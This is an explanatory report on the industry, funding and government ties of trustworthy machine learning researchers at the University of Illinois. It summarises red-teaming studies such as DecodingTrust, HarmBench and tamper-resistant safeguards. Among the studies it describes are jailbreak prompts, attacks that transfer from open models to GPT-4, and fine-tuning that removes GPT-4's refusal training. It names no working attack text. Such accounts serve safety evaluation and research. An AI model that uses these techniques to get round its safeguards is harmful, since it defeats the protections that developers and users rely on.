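# Industry and government partnerships of trustworthy machine learning researchers at the University of Illinois

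## The Illinois researchers, their partners and the records that show the ties

Trustworthy machine learning is research on whether learned systems stay accurate, private, fair and safe under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Several groups at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign work in this field, much of the time with technology companies, federal agencies, other universities and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Some of these partners build the systems that the researchers test, and some pay for the testing, so it is reasonable to ask whether the partnerships affect which risks the researchers study.

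In AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024), Li, a computer scientist who has spent most of her faculty career at Illinois, said that language models may withhold private information when the prompt contains "in confidence" and may leak it when the prompt contains "confidently". The result comes from DecodingTrust, a joint assessment of OpenAI's GPT models. One word can therefore affect whether a chatbot that was told personal news about a colleague includes it in a message to the rest of the office, even though the news is equally private in both cases and no attacker is involved.

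Machine learning systems are also vulnerable to attackers. According to the abstract of a talk Li gave in 2019, the University of Chicago's *Secure Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2019), this is because they are designed to assume that the data they meet in use resemble their training data, and they make no allowance for someone who deliberately manipulates either. Li told Seidlitz (2023), in *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI*, that nobody can defend a system against every conceivable manipulation, so researchers must first define a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. A partner could matter here, because a researcher who has only chat access to a model will find it hard to study an attacker who holds its internal parameters, and the developer decides who gets further access.

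### Who the researchers are

Bo Li leads the Secure Learning Lab. She says its long-term goal is to make machine learning systems robust, private and able to cope with new data, with guarantees. The University of Chicago's computer science department announced that she would leave her assistant professorship at Illinois and join it as an associate professor in July 2023. By March 2025, Illinois again described her as one of its professors, and the current faculty list of its computer science department, the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, gives her title as Abbasi Associate Professor.

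Li also founded a company, Virtue AI, with Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo. It sells tools for testing and guarding other firms' AI systems. *Virtue AI*, a page by the investor Lightspeed, dates the firm to 2024 and lists Li as chief executive. The firm had raised $30 million by April 2025, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported, based on an internal post, that Li, Song and Koyejo were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division. It is unclear whether Li is on leave from Illinois or holds both posts.

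A second Bo Li, a statistician who works on climate and environmental data, left Illinois for Washington University in St. Louis in 2024, according to WashU's *Li named Stanley A. Sawyer professor* (2026). None of the ties described here are hers.

Daniel Kang is an assistant professor in the Siebel School with a courtesy appointment in electrical and computer engineering. He earned his doctorate at Stanford and was then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, according to *Daniel Kang*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences. His group studies language model agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them browse, run code and act over many steps, and focuses on the harm these agents could do. It is best known for its benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules for comparing models. CVE-Bench measures how well agents find and exploit real software vulnerabilities,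 and InjecAgent was among the first benchmarks for agent safety. *Daniel Kang*, a biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, adds that leading laboratories and governments use both benchmarks. People often supply such biographies themselves, so confirmation from one of those laboratories or governments would be stronger evidence.

Gagandeep Singh and Huan Zhang run separate groups that share a method, neural network verification. Red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, can turn up failures but can't show that none remain. Verification aims at a proof. Take an image classifier that gives each possible label $j$ a score $f_j(x)$ for an image $x$, and an image $x_0$ whose correct label is $c$. The verifier tries to establish that

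$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\Big(f_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c} f_j(x)\Big) > 0,$$

which means that the correct label still wins for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. The exact minimum is usually too expensive to compute, so a typical tool computes a value that the minimum cannot fall below. If that value is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the tool must tighten its estimate or find an actual image that fools the classifier. The guarantee stops at $\varepsilon$: an attacker who changes the pixels by more, or who rotates the image, falls outside it.

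Singh finished his doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2020 and was in his first year on the Illinois faculty in October 2021, according to *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award* (Seidlitz, 2021). He is an assistant professor in the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science and leads the FOCAL (Formally Certified Automation and Learning) Lab. The school's page, *Gagandeep Singh*, lists him as teaching a course on trustworthy AI systems every autumn from 2022 to 2025. An undated VMware Research page, also titled *Gagandeep Singh*, lists him as an affiliated researcher, but the affiliation may well have lapsed, since the page mentions no professional service later than 2021.

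Zhang is in a different department, electrical and computer engineering. He became an assistant professor there in August 2023 after a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Huan Zhang*. His team develops α,β-CROWN, an open-source verifier that won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Huan Zhang*. An older profile, the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Bo Li*, lists Li as a first-prize winner in the 2022 competition too, so she and Zhang were probably on the same team a year before he came to Illinois.

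David Forsyth is a senior computer vision researcher. He came to Illinois from Berkeley and has held the Fulton Watson Copp Chair in Computer Science since 2014, according to *Dr. David Forsyth*, his page at TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago where he has a secondary post. He is included here mainly because Li named him to Seidlitz as her mentor at Illinois.

Lav Varshney, of electrical and computer engineering, led the Information and Intelligence Group, which joined a federal consortium on AI safety in 2024. He has since left for Stony Brook University, whose *Director Lav Varshney shares his vision for Stony Brook's AI Innovation Institute* (2025) dates his arrival to the beginning of autumn 2025.

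One group's ties do not extend to the others. Kang has no share in Li's company awards, and the consortium announcement names only Varshney's group.

### Four kinds of tie and what each one obliges

A tie here means any recorded link between a researcher and an outside organization. Of the four kinds, co-authorship involves the least obligation. Co-authors share credit and responsibility for the paper, and mostly owe nothing further, although an author at a company may need the employer's permission to publish.

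Model access covers what a researcher can do with a developer's model. The most limited form is an API, an online interface through which outsiders send inputs and receive outputs under the same terms of service as any customer. With the fullest access, a researcher can inspect the model's internal parameters. Developers often attach conditions to anything beyond the public interface, such as confidentiality or advance notice of flaws. Schmidt Sciences' *Bo Li* describes a project of Li's on how much access different levels of evaluation need.

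A researcher's obligations to a funder depend on the legal form of the funding. Employment and ownership also count as partnerships here, and they are stronger ties than any research award because an employee takes direction from the employer and an owner gains when the product sells.

Varshney's group became a member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, set up in February 2024. Members of such organisations usually sign an agreement that sets out their obligations. This can be a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, under which a federal laboratory may contribute staff and facilities to joint work but no funds. *Grainger Engineering's Information and Intelligence group announces participation in Department of Commerce* (2024), a notice from the Grainger College of Engineering,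 gives the consortium's purpose and size, more than 200 members, but not their obligations, so the agreement itself is needed to establish them.

One arrangement can combine several kinds of support. Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, chose Kang and Li for its AI safety programme. Kang's support included computing from the Center for AI Safety and API access from OpenAI, according to Adams (2025) in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Kang's project builds benchmarks of what AI agents can do in cybersecurity, so OpenAI is supplying part of what is needed to run tests for which its own models are obvious candidates. The arrangement saves money but leaves OpenAI in control of some of the project's resources.

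### Grants, contracts and gifts

With a grant, the researcher proposes the question and the funder decides whether to pay for it. The researcher must then spend the money on the proposed work, submit reports and keep proper accounts, but doesn't owe a particular result. For example, Singh's 2023 award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, funded his own proposal to build incremental neural network verifiers. The funder still influences the research by choosing the subject of each programme. In 2022, Singh won NSF money under a programme on next-generation networks for a proposal on provably robust machine learning in cellular networks. He already worked on the method, and the application matched the programme, but the award notice doesn't show whether he would have chosen that application anyway.

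Under a contract, the funder specifies the work it wants, and the researcher must deliver it on an agreed schedule. Federal law requires an agency to use a contract when it is buying something for the government's own use, and a grant when it is supporting work for a public purpose. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency takes a substantial part in the work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Department of Defense and supported Li's lab, uses all of these forms. Whichever form it uses, DARPA tends to define the problem before it invites proposals, so it plays a larger part in setting the research question than the legal form alone would suggest.

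A donor may name a broad purpose for a gift but cannot demand a product in return. Endowed chairs are the clearest example. *Gifts in action* (Schmitt, 2021), an article about Forsyth's chair, explains that individual or corporate gifts pay for these chairs and that the holder spends the investment income on research. On paper, gifts leave researchers the most freedom, but researchers who hope for another gift know that a company that gives every year can decide to stop.

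Everyday usage blurs the distinctions among all three. University pages call almost any payment an "award", and companies make "grants" that may legally be gifts. The Amazon-Illinois Center on AI for Interactive Conversational Experiences, a joint venture of the company and the university, gave Singh a grant in November 2023 to verify the fairness of language models. *Jiaqi Ma receives AICE grant* (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, 2026) reported another in October 2026, to Ma, an assistant professor outside the groups described above. In both cases a sponsor chose the general subject, conversational systems, and faculty members receive money for projects within it, but what they owe in return can't be determined from the word "grant".

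### What the records can and cannot prove

An author list is proof of joint work, but not of who chose the question or did most of the work, and it can leave out a commercial link. For example, the publications page of Mintong Kang, a researcher who has worked in Li's lab (and a different person from Daniel Kang), includes a 2026 paper on red teaming for AI agents by Li, Song, Koyejo and many others. Those three founded Virtue AI, whose products include a red-teaming platform. They had written DecodingTrust together in 2023, before the company existed, so their shared interest did not begin with the business.

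An award record shows that a funder paid a researcher, or at least promised to, but not that the money influenced the research. Stronger evidence of influence would be a researcher changing subject after the money arrived, or a call for proposals that closely matches the work that followed. Dates help only if they are precise enough to show the order of events. Li's older profile lists 2019 awards from Amazon, Facebook and IBM without giving months, so it can't show whether they came before or after her talk on adversarial attacks that April. Profiles can also include awards from before a researcher came to Illinois. Zhang's Illinois profile lists a Schmidt Sciences fellowship from 2022, when he was still at Carnegie Mellon.

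Disclosure statements, in which authors declare their funding or describe how they warned a developer about a flaw, are the closest records to a first-hand account of a tie. Their contents depend on what the authors thought worth declaring and what the journal or conference required. Sponsorship announcements are weaker evidence because their writers want the partnership to look good, but they are usually reliable on dates and names.

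Directories go out of date and contradict one another. Li belongs to ACTION, an NSF-funded institute on AI and cybersecurity based at the University of California, Santa Barbara. ACTION's page *Bo Li* lists her as a co-principal investigator with an Illinois email address, while AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists her as a faculty researcher at the University of Chicago. Anyone who used both pages to count partnerships by university would count hers twice, once for Illinois and once for Chicago.

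### The main ties by date

The table leaves out undated ties, including much of Kang's funding. Kang's homepage lists Emergent Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Google and NSF as supporters without giving years or amounts.

| Date | Tie | Researcher or group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Research awards from Amazon, Facebook and IBM | Li | Siebel School of Computing and Data Science |
| 2020 | NSF early-career award; another Amazon award | Li | Siebel School of Computing and Data Science |
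| 2021–2022 | Awards from Facebook (2021) and Google (2022) | Li | Siebel School of Computing and Data Science |
| 2022 | Schmidt Sciences fellowship | Zhang, then at Carnegie Mellon | Schmidt Sciences |
| August 2022 | NSF award on cellular networks | Singh | Singh |
| February–November 2023 | NSF early-career award, Google award, Amazon-Illinois grant | Singh | Singh |
| By June 2023 | DARPA award; part in the ACTION institute | Li | Seidlitz |
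| 2023 | DecodingTrust | Li and co-authors | AIhub |
| February 2024 | Provisional membership of the NIST consortium | Varshney's group | The Grainger College of Engineering |
| 2024 | Founding of Virtue AI | Li | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | Schmidt Sciences AI safety funding | Kang and Li, separately | Adams |
| 2025–2026 | MathWorks award (2025); NSF early-career award (2026) | Zhang | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
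| June 2026 | Move to Meta Superintelligence Labs | Li | Axios |
| October 2026 | Amazon-Illinois grant | Jiaqi Ma | University of Illinois School of Information Sciences |

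## Author lists: joint papers with Berkeley, Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and Microsoft

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has co-authors from Berkeley, Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and Microsoft. It examines whether the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were reliable enough for sensitive work such as healthcare and finance. The tests covered eight areas, which were toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, fairness, machine ethics (whether a model recognises that an act is wrong), and robustness to deliberately altered text, to text unlike the training data and to misleading examples in the prompt. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was easier to mislead with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions), possibly because it follows instructions more precisely.

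### The 19 authors of DecodingTrust

| Institution given on the paper | Number | Authors, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 11 | Weixin Chen, Ritik Dutta, Mintong Kang, Bo Li, Mantas Mazeika, Hengzhi Pei, Boxin Wang, Chulin Xie, Zidi Xiong, Chejian Xu, Chenhui Zhang |
| Stanford University | 4 | Simran Arora, Sanmi Koyejo, Rylan Schaeffer, Sang Truong |
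| University of California, Berkeley | 2 | Dan Hendrycks (also Center for AI Safety), Dawn Song |
| Microsoft | 1 | Zinan Lin |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | 1 | Yu Cheng (part of the work at Microsoft Research) |

All seven people listed as lead authors were at Illinois, as were the paper's two contacts, Boxin Wang and Li. The author list ends with Koyejo, Song and Li, three of the four founders of Virtue AI. In machine learning, the last people listed are usually the senior researchers who supervised the work.

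Microsoft's involvement raises the most obvious question about independence, because the company was a major investor in OpenAI and sold products built on GPT models. Lin worked at Microsoft. Cheng had moved to Hong Kong but, according to a footnote, did part of the work while at Microsoft Research, so Microsoft has one author by printed affiliation and two by where the work was done. Li told Stanford HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that risk assessments and stress tests should come from a trusted third party and not only from the company itself. DecodingTrust arguably still meets that standard, since only one or two of its 19 authors were from Microsoft and it reported unfavourable results. Under adversarial prompts, the probability of toxic output rose to almost 100% for both models. The author list doesn't show whether anyone at Microsoft asked for a test to be dropped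 or softened.

Other institutions have since presented DecodingTrust as at least partly theirs. Stanford HAI described it as the work of Koyejo and Li, with collaborators from Berkeley and Microsoft Research. That description omits the Center for AI Safety and the names of the other 17 authors, including Li's six fellow lead authors. Microsoft Research lists the paper among its own publications. The University of Chicago announced that Li, whom it called "Neubauer Associate Professor", had won an award for it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. DecodingTrust lists no Chicago affiliation for any author. Li was due to start there in July 2023, and the paper gives the job she held when she did the research.

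### How the authors knew one another

Two of the senior collaborators had a connection to Li or to Illinois before DecodingTrust. One was Song, with whom Li worked at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher in 2017 and 2018. Li had finished her doctorate at Vanderbilt in 2016, and she joined the Illinois faculty in 2018, according to her University of Chicago profile. She and Song kept writing together, and AI Secure's *Research Statement*, on the website of Li's lab, lists their joint paper on attacks against deep reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and error. Song therefore probably joined DecodingTrust more because of this working relationship than because of any agreement between Berkeley and Illinois.

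Koyejo was an associate professor in the Illinois computer science department before he moved to Stanford, according to Stanford Medicine's *Sanmi Koyejo*. DecodingTrust lists him only under Stanford. His homepage, *Sanmi Koyejo*, still lists an adjunct post at Illinois, but it is undated, so it doesn't show whether he held the post in 2023. If he did, a fuller list of affiliations would have shown 12 people with an Illinois position.

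Mazeika moved from Illinois to the Center for AI Safety. DecodingTrust and a February 2024 paper list him under Illinois alone, and an August 2024 paper lists him under both institutions. The Center's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) gives 2024 as the year he joined the Center, where he is now a research scientist. His name on DecodingTrust is therefore not evidence of a tie to the Center, whose only author on that paper was Hendrycks. Mazeika has since become one of the 60 members of the European Commission's scientific panel that advises on general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act.

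Li, Song and Koyejo wrote papers together before they founded Virtue AI and worked at Meta for about four months. When they joined Meta in June 2026, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental research lab, according to Axios. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the company, which a Meta spokesman attributed to clashing work styles. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, a trade press account based on Gold's report, names all three founders among those leaving.

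Gold also reported that Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST. Its founders include three of the people who evaluated OpenAI's models in 2023. That evaluation, DecodingTrust, came before the company, so the business could not have affected the results, though it might have affected the founders' later papers.

### AdvGLUE and Microsoft

Li's group was already working with Microsoft in 2021. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had eight authors: five from Microsoft, two from Illinois (Boxin Wang and Li) and one from Zhejiang University in China (Chejian Xu). The researchers started from GLUE, an established set of language tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They altered the text using 14 existing methods that are supposed to fool a model without changing the meaning for a human reader, and kept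 the examples that fooled several models.

Human annotators checked the remaining examples. Around 90% of the automatically generated examples had either changed the meaning of the sentence or misled people as well as models. A model that gets such an example "wrong" may be giving a sensible answer, so keeping these examples would have exaggerated how fragile the models were. The final AdvGLUE test set has 4,978 examples. Every model did much worse on it than on the original tasks. The large version of ELECTRA, one of the language models tested, fell from an average score of 93.16 to 41.69.

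AdvGLUE and DecodingTrust are both Illinois–Microsoft papers, and DecodingTrust reused AdvGLUE for part of its robustness testing. Four people worked on both: Boxin Wang, Xu, Cheng and Li. By the time DecodingTrust came out, Xu had moved from Zhejiang to Illinois and Cheng from Microsoft to Hong Kong. Cheng was the only one of the five Microsoft researchers on AdvGLUE who also worked on DecodingTrust.

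### HarmBench and the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety has a much larger part in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Seven of its 12 authors were at the Center, one of them also at Carnegie Mellon and another also at Berkeley. Three were at Illinois: Mazeika, Li and Forsyth. Of the other two, one was at Berkeley and one at Microsoft.

HarmBench is a benchmark for automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a model do something harmful. Many research groups had published methods for this, but they had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, so nobody could tell which method was best. The usual measure is the attack success rate. For a harmful behaviour $y$, a red-teaming method $g$ and a target model $f$, it is

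$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the prompts that the method produces, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply up to a length of $T$ tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), and $c$ is 1 if a classifier judges that the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Earlier papers had paid little attention to $T$. Mazeika and colleagues found that with the simple phrase-matching classifiers then in use, changing $T$ alone could move the success rate by up to 30%, which is enough to make a comparison between two papers meaningless. They fixed $T$ at 512 and introduced a more reliable way of judging replies.

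The benchmark covers 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. The team tested 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no method worked against all of them and that no defence stopped every method. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The team also used the benchmark to develop a training method that made a model more resistant to one of the best-known attacks.

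Several companies influenced HarmBench without having an author on it. To decide what counted as harmful, the team used GPT-4 to combine the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into a summary, then wrote the behaviours by hand with the summary as a guide. The policies were public, so this required no partnership, but they probably had more effect on which risks the benchmark covers than the paper's one Microsoft author did.

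### Safeguards for open-weight models

Mazeika, Li and Hendrycks worked together again on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it may be able to remove the refusals with a few steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning.

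Their threat model is an attacker with full access to the parameters but limited computing power. They leave out anyone who could afford a large fraction of the cost of training the original model, since that person could simply train one without safeguards. Their method, TAR, simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta).$$

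The first term, averaged over many simulated attacks, is large when the safeguard fails after an attack. The second is large when the model loses its ordinary abilities, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to destroy all the model's abilities, both useful and dangerous.

The team tested the safeguards against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training. The safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and did far better than 12 earlier methods. The team included some attacks because they had broken earlier versions of TAR, which makes the test more convincing than one limited to attacks the designers expected to beat. However, the result covers fine-tuning by an attacker with a limited budget, and the safeguards' threat model did not include jailbreaking prompts.

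The parameters of an open-weight model are publicly available, so the team could study this attacker without a developer's help. Illinois therefore did not need its partners on the paper for access to a model.

The 15 authors came from nine institutions. Six were at Illinois and six at the Center for AI Safety, with Tamirisa and Mazeika at both. Song was at Berkeley, and four authors worked for Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. All six Illinois authors listed a second affiliation with the Center, the University of Chicago or an organisation called Lapis Labs, so the whole Illinois contribution could also be credited to other institutions.

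### AIR-Bench, Stanford and Virtue AI

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has the weakest Illinois connection of these papers. Only one of its 12 authors, Andy Zhou, listed Illinois, along with Lapis Labs. Li listed Virtue AI and the University of Chicago. Four other authors, including Song, also listed Virtue AI, and three authors, including Percy Liang, listed Stanford. Koyejo was not among them, so the Stanford link is separate from the one in DecodingTrust.

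The team extracted 314 specific risks from eight government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. They grouped the risks into 45 broader categories, wrote 5,694 prompts to test them, and measured how often 22 models refused. Average refusal rates ranged from 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to 15% for DBRX Instruct. Models were especially unlikely to refuse requests for advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine, or to make automated decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan.

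Li also co-wrote HarmBench, which came out a few months before AIR-Bench and was among the older benchmarks that the AIR-Bench team checked against their 45 categories. HarmBench covered only 12, while the best of the older benchmarks covered 32. The team described HarmBench's focus as catastrophic risks. Researchers with much the same interests had thus produced quite different lists of risks within six months, one with the Center for AI Safety and the other with Virtue AI. The choice of partner may be a reason, but the two projects' stated aims also explain the difference.

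By April 2025, Virtue AI was selling guardrails that stop AI tools from producing output that breaks company policies or government regulations, according to Axios. The company therefore has a commercial interest in a benchmark that shows how often models fail to follow such rules. The authors listed the affiliation and published the prompts, replies and scores, so readers can check whether the results favour anyone.

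GPT-4o both helped to write the prompts and judged the replies, which the authors acknowledge could bias the scores, although its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also accept that refusing everything would not be ideal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that AIR-Bench tests only single exchanges, while real risks can develop over a conversation, and that it doesn't explain how a score translates into risk once a model is in use. The paper does credit the benchmark with making clear whose definition of harm it applies.

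### The five papers compared

In the table, an author with two affiliations counts in both columns. Cheng counts for Microsoft in 2021 but not in 2023.

| Paper | All authors | Illinois | Microsoft | Center for AI Safety | Stanford | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues, 2021 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 19 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
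| HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues, February 2024 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues, July 2024 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tamper-resistant safeguards, Tamirisa and colleagues, August 2024 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Li is the only person on all five papers. Forsyth is on one, and Daniel Kang, Singh, Huan Zhang and Varshney are on none, so these are mostly the ties of one research group and its former members. Microsoft's share of authors falls from more than half to none, while the Center for AI Safety has a large share on two of the three papers from 2024. These patterns deserve little weight, because the five papers stand out for their partners and are a poor sample of the 236 publications that Illinois's research directory lists for Li.

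The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is much thinner. Li, Song and Koyejo were still writing together in 2026, on a paper about red teaming AI agents. For the Center for AI Safety, csauthors.net's *Mantas Mazeika* lists several papers from 2025, including a benchmark that separates a model's honesty from its accuracy and a study of the values that emerge in AI systems. But the page gives no affiliations, so it doesn't show whether any were written with Illinois researchers. It is unconfirmed whether Illinois researchers have kept publishing with Microsoft or the Center since 2024.

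### Contributions that author lists miss

The institution an author lists may not be where the work happened. On the paper about open-weight models, Tamirisa gave an Illinois email address and three affiliations. Only a footnote mentions that he did part of the work as an intern at the Center for AI Safety. Interns often return to their universities before a paper comes out, and without a footnote, the host's contribution goes unrecorded.

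Author lists can also include people who made no real contribution to the research but were added out of respect or in return for money or equipment, a practice called courtesy authorship. There is no sign of it in these five papers, but an author list alone wouldn't reveal it. Notes about who did what help a little. DecodingTrust and AIR-Bench mark their lead authors, and the open-weight paper marks two people who contributed equally and two who advised equally. HarmBench has no such marks, so a reader can't tell what its one Microsoft author contributed.

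Unpaid help is the hardest to identify. Advice from a colleague at a company might change a project's direction and be acknowledged with a line of thanks at most. Permission to use someone's data may not be acknowledged at all. Wang and colleagues did record that the creators of two earlier datasets let them include examples in AdvGLUE, but this permission doesn't make either group's institution a partner. The crowd workers who checked the AdvGLUE examples aren't authors either, although their judgements led the team to discard most of what the automatic methods had produced.

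## Disclosure statements: how the researchers reach developers' models and report flaws

A developer's help with access to a model is more likely to be mentioned in a paper's methods section or ethics statement than in its author list. In the ethics statement, researchers also explain whether they warned the developer about the flaws they found. The clearest statements from Illinois concern OpenAI, which in one case asked the researchers to keep part of their work private.

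### What each level of access allows researchers to measure

| Access | What the researcher can do | What this makes measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Send text, adjust a few settings and read the replies | How often a released model refuses, makes mistakes or produces harmful text |
| Early or subsidised API | The same, but before release or at lower cost | The same things, either in time for the developer to respond or on a larger number of prompts |
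| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model further without seeing its parameters | Whether the model's safeguards survive further training |
| Full weights (all the parameters) | Run a private copy, inspect it and change it | How the model arrives at its output, and what an attacker who holds the model could do |

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed seven developers' policies and found that most APIs return only the finished text, but that in early 2024 OpenAI's also returned the scores of the five most likely next tokens. Those scores help researchers see how close the model came to a different answer.

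An outside tester using an API also often can't tell whether the model itself refused a request, a separate filter caught it, or the interface cut off the reply. The developer can change or withdraw the model between tests.

Early access lets outsiders find a flaw while the developer still has time to fix it, but the developer decides whom to invite. Subsidised access, such as the API access OpenAI provided for Kang's Schmidt Sciences project, mainly helps a group afford more tests.

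Researchers who have a model's full weights can calculate how a small change in the input or the parameters would alter the output, as the team behind the tamper-resistant safeguards did. They also don't need an account that the developer could suspend. The models with the most users are often closed, though. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers would like to test the systems that millions of people use, but the developers rarely allow the deep access that rigorous testing requires.

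### DecodingTrust's access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues needed only OpenAI's API to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for DecodingTrust. Because OpenAI kept updating its models, they chose fixed versions dated 1 March 2023 for GPT-3.5 and 14 March 2023 for GPT-4. Another team can repeat the tests on these versions for as long as OpenAI keeps them online.

The API let the researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They set it to 0 for tasks with a right answer, so that the same prompt would produce almost the same reply each time. For toxicity, they set it to 1, collected 25 replies to each prompt and scored the most toxic one, because a model that is usually polite may still occasionally produce a toxic reply.

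To test robustness, the researchers looked for wording that misleads a model. Such wording is easier to find with access to the model's internals, which they didn't have for the GPT models, so they searched on three open models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, and then tried the same text on the GPT models. One type of attack developed on Alpaca succeeded against GPT-4 89.2% of the time in a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Someone with GPT-4's parameters could have searched on GPT-4 itself, so these results probably understate what such an attacker could do.

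The lack of access also limited what the team could explain, because OpenAI had not published the models' training data. The researchers had to guess which inputs would be unfamiliar to the models, so they asked about recent events that they presumed the models had not seen. They also could not check directly whether the training data included a well-known archive of emails from the energy company Enron, but they concluded that it very likely did because the models could supply addresses from the archive.

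The paper doesn't mention special access in its description of how the team reached the models, its acknowledgements or its list of limitations. The acknowledgements name several funders, including Amazon, eBay and Google, but not OpenAI or Microsoft. The published tests appear to have required only the public API.

Because the tests needed only text in and text out, the team could also run them on open models. The smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 came first or joint first in four of the eight areas: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and fairness. The authors warn that a model can score well on fairness while predicting poorly, so the fairness result deserves some caution. Still, a team that included Microsoft staff published a comparison in which a competitor's free model beat OpenAI's in half of the areas.

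### Microsoft's product check and the report to OpenAI

After the tests, Wang and colleagues wrote on Microsoft Research's website that the research team had worked with Microsoft's product groups to confirm that the potential vulnerabilities did not affect the services customers were then using. They added that they had shared the research with OpenAI, which had noted the potential vulnerabilities in the system cards for the relevant models. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

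The claim about Microsoft's services is plausible because, as the article explains, finished applications add protections around a model, and DecodingTrust tested the models without them. But the article mentions no outside reviewer, only the researchers and Microsoft, whose products were being checked. It also doesn't identify the products or describe the tests, so a reader can't tell whether the check covered all eight areas. The check applied only to the services of the time, which Microsoft has had years to change.

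Researchers at Illinois could hardly have done this check alone, because as customers they could not have seen how Microsoft's products process a request internally. The check is therefore probably the most practical benefit of Microsoft's involvement in the project. Microsoft also gained from it, because it could reassure its customers in the same article that described the flaws.

The only evidence of the report to OpenAI is the authors' own statement. Their statement about system cards should be the easiest to verify because OpenAI publishes them, but the article neither names nor quotes the cards. Even a matching warning in a card would not confirm the authors' account, because OpenAI's own testers could have found the same weakness.

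### Kang's group and OpenAI

Daniel Kang's group has had closer dealings with OpenAI. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) examined whether further training could undo GPT-4's safeguards. RLHF, or reinforcement learning with human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it partly to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Five of the six authors were at Illinois and the sixth at Stanford.

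OpenAI did not generally offer fine-tuning of GPT-4 at the time and had not set a price for it, so the researchers estimated one from what OpenAI charged for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. They described the study as part of "a red-teaming effort in collaboration with OpenAI", so they evidently had permission that ordinary customers lacked. They could only upload pairs of prompts and responses and choose how many times the model would go through them, and they never saw the model's parameters.

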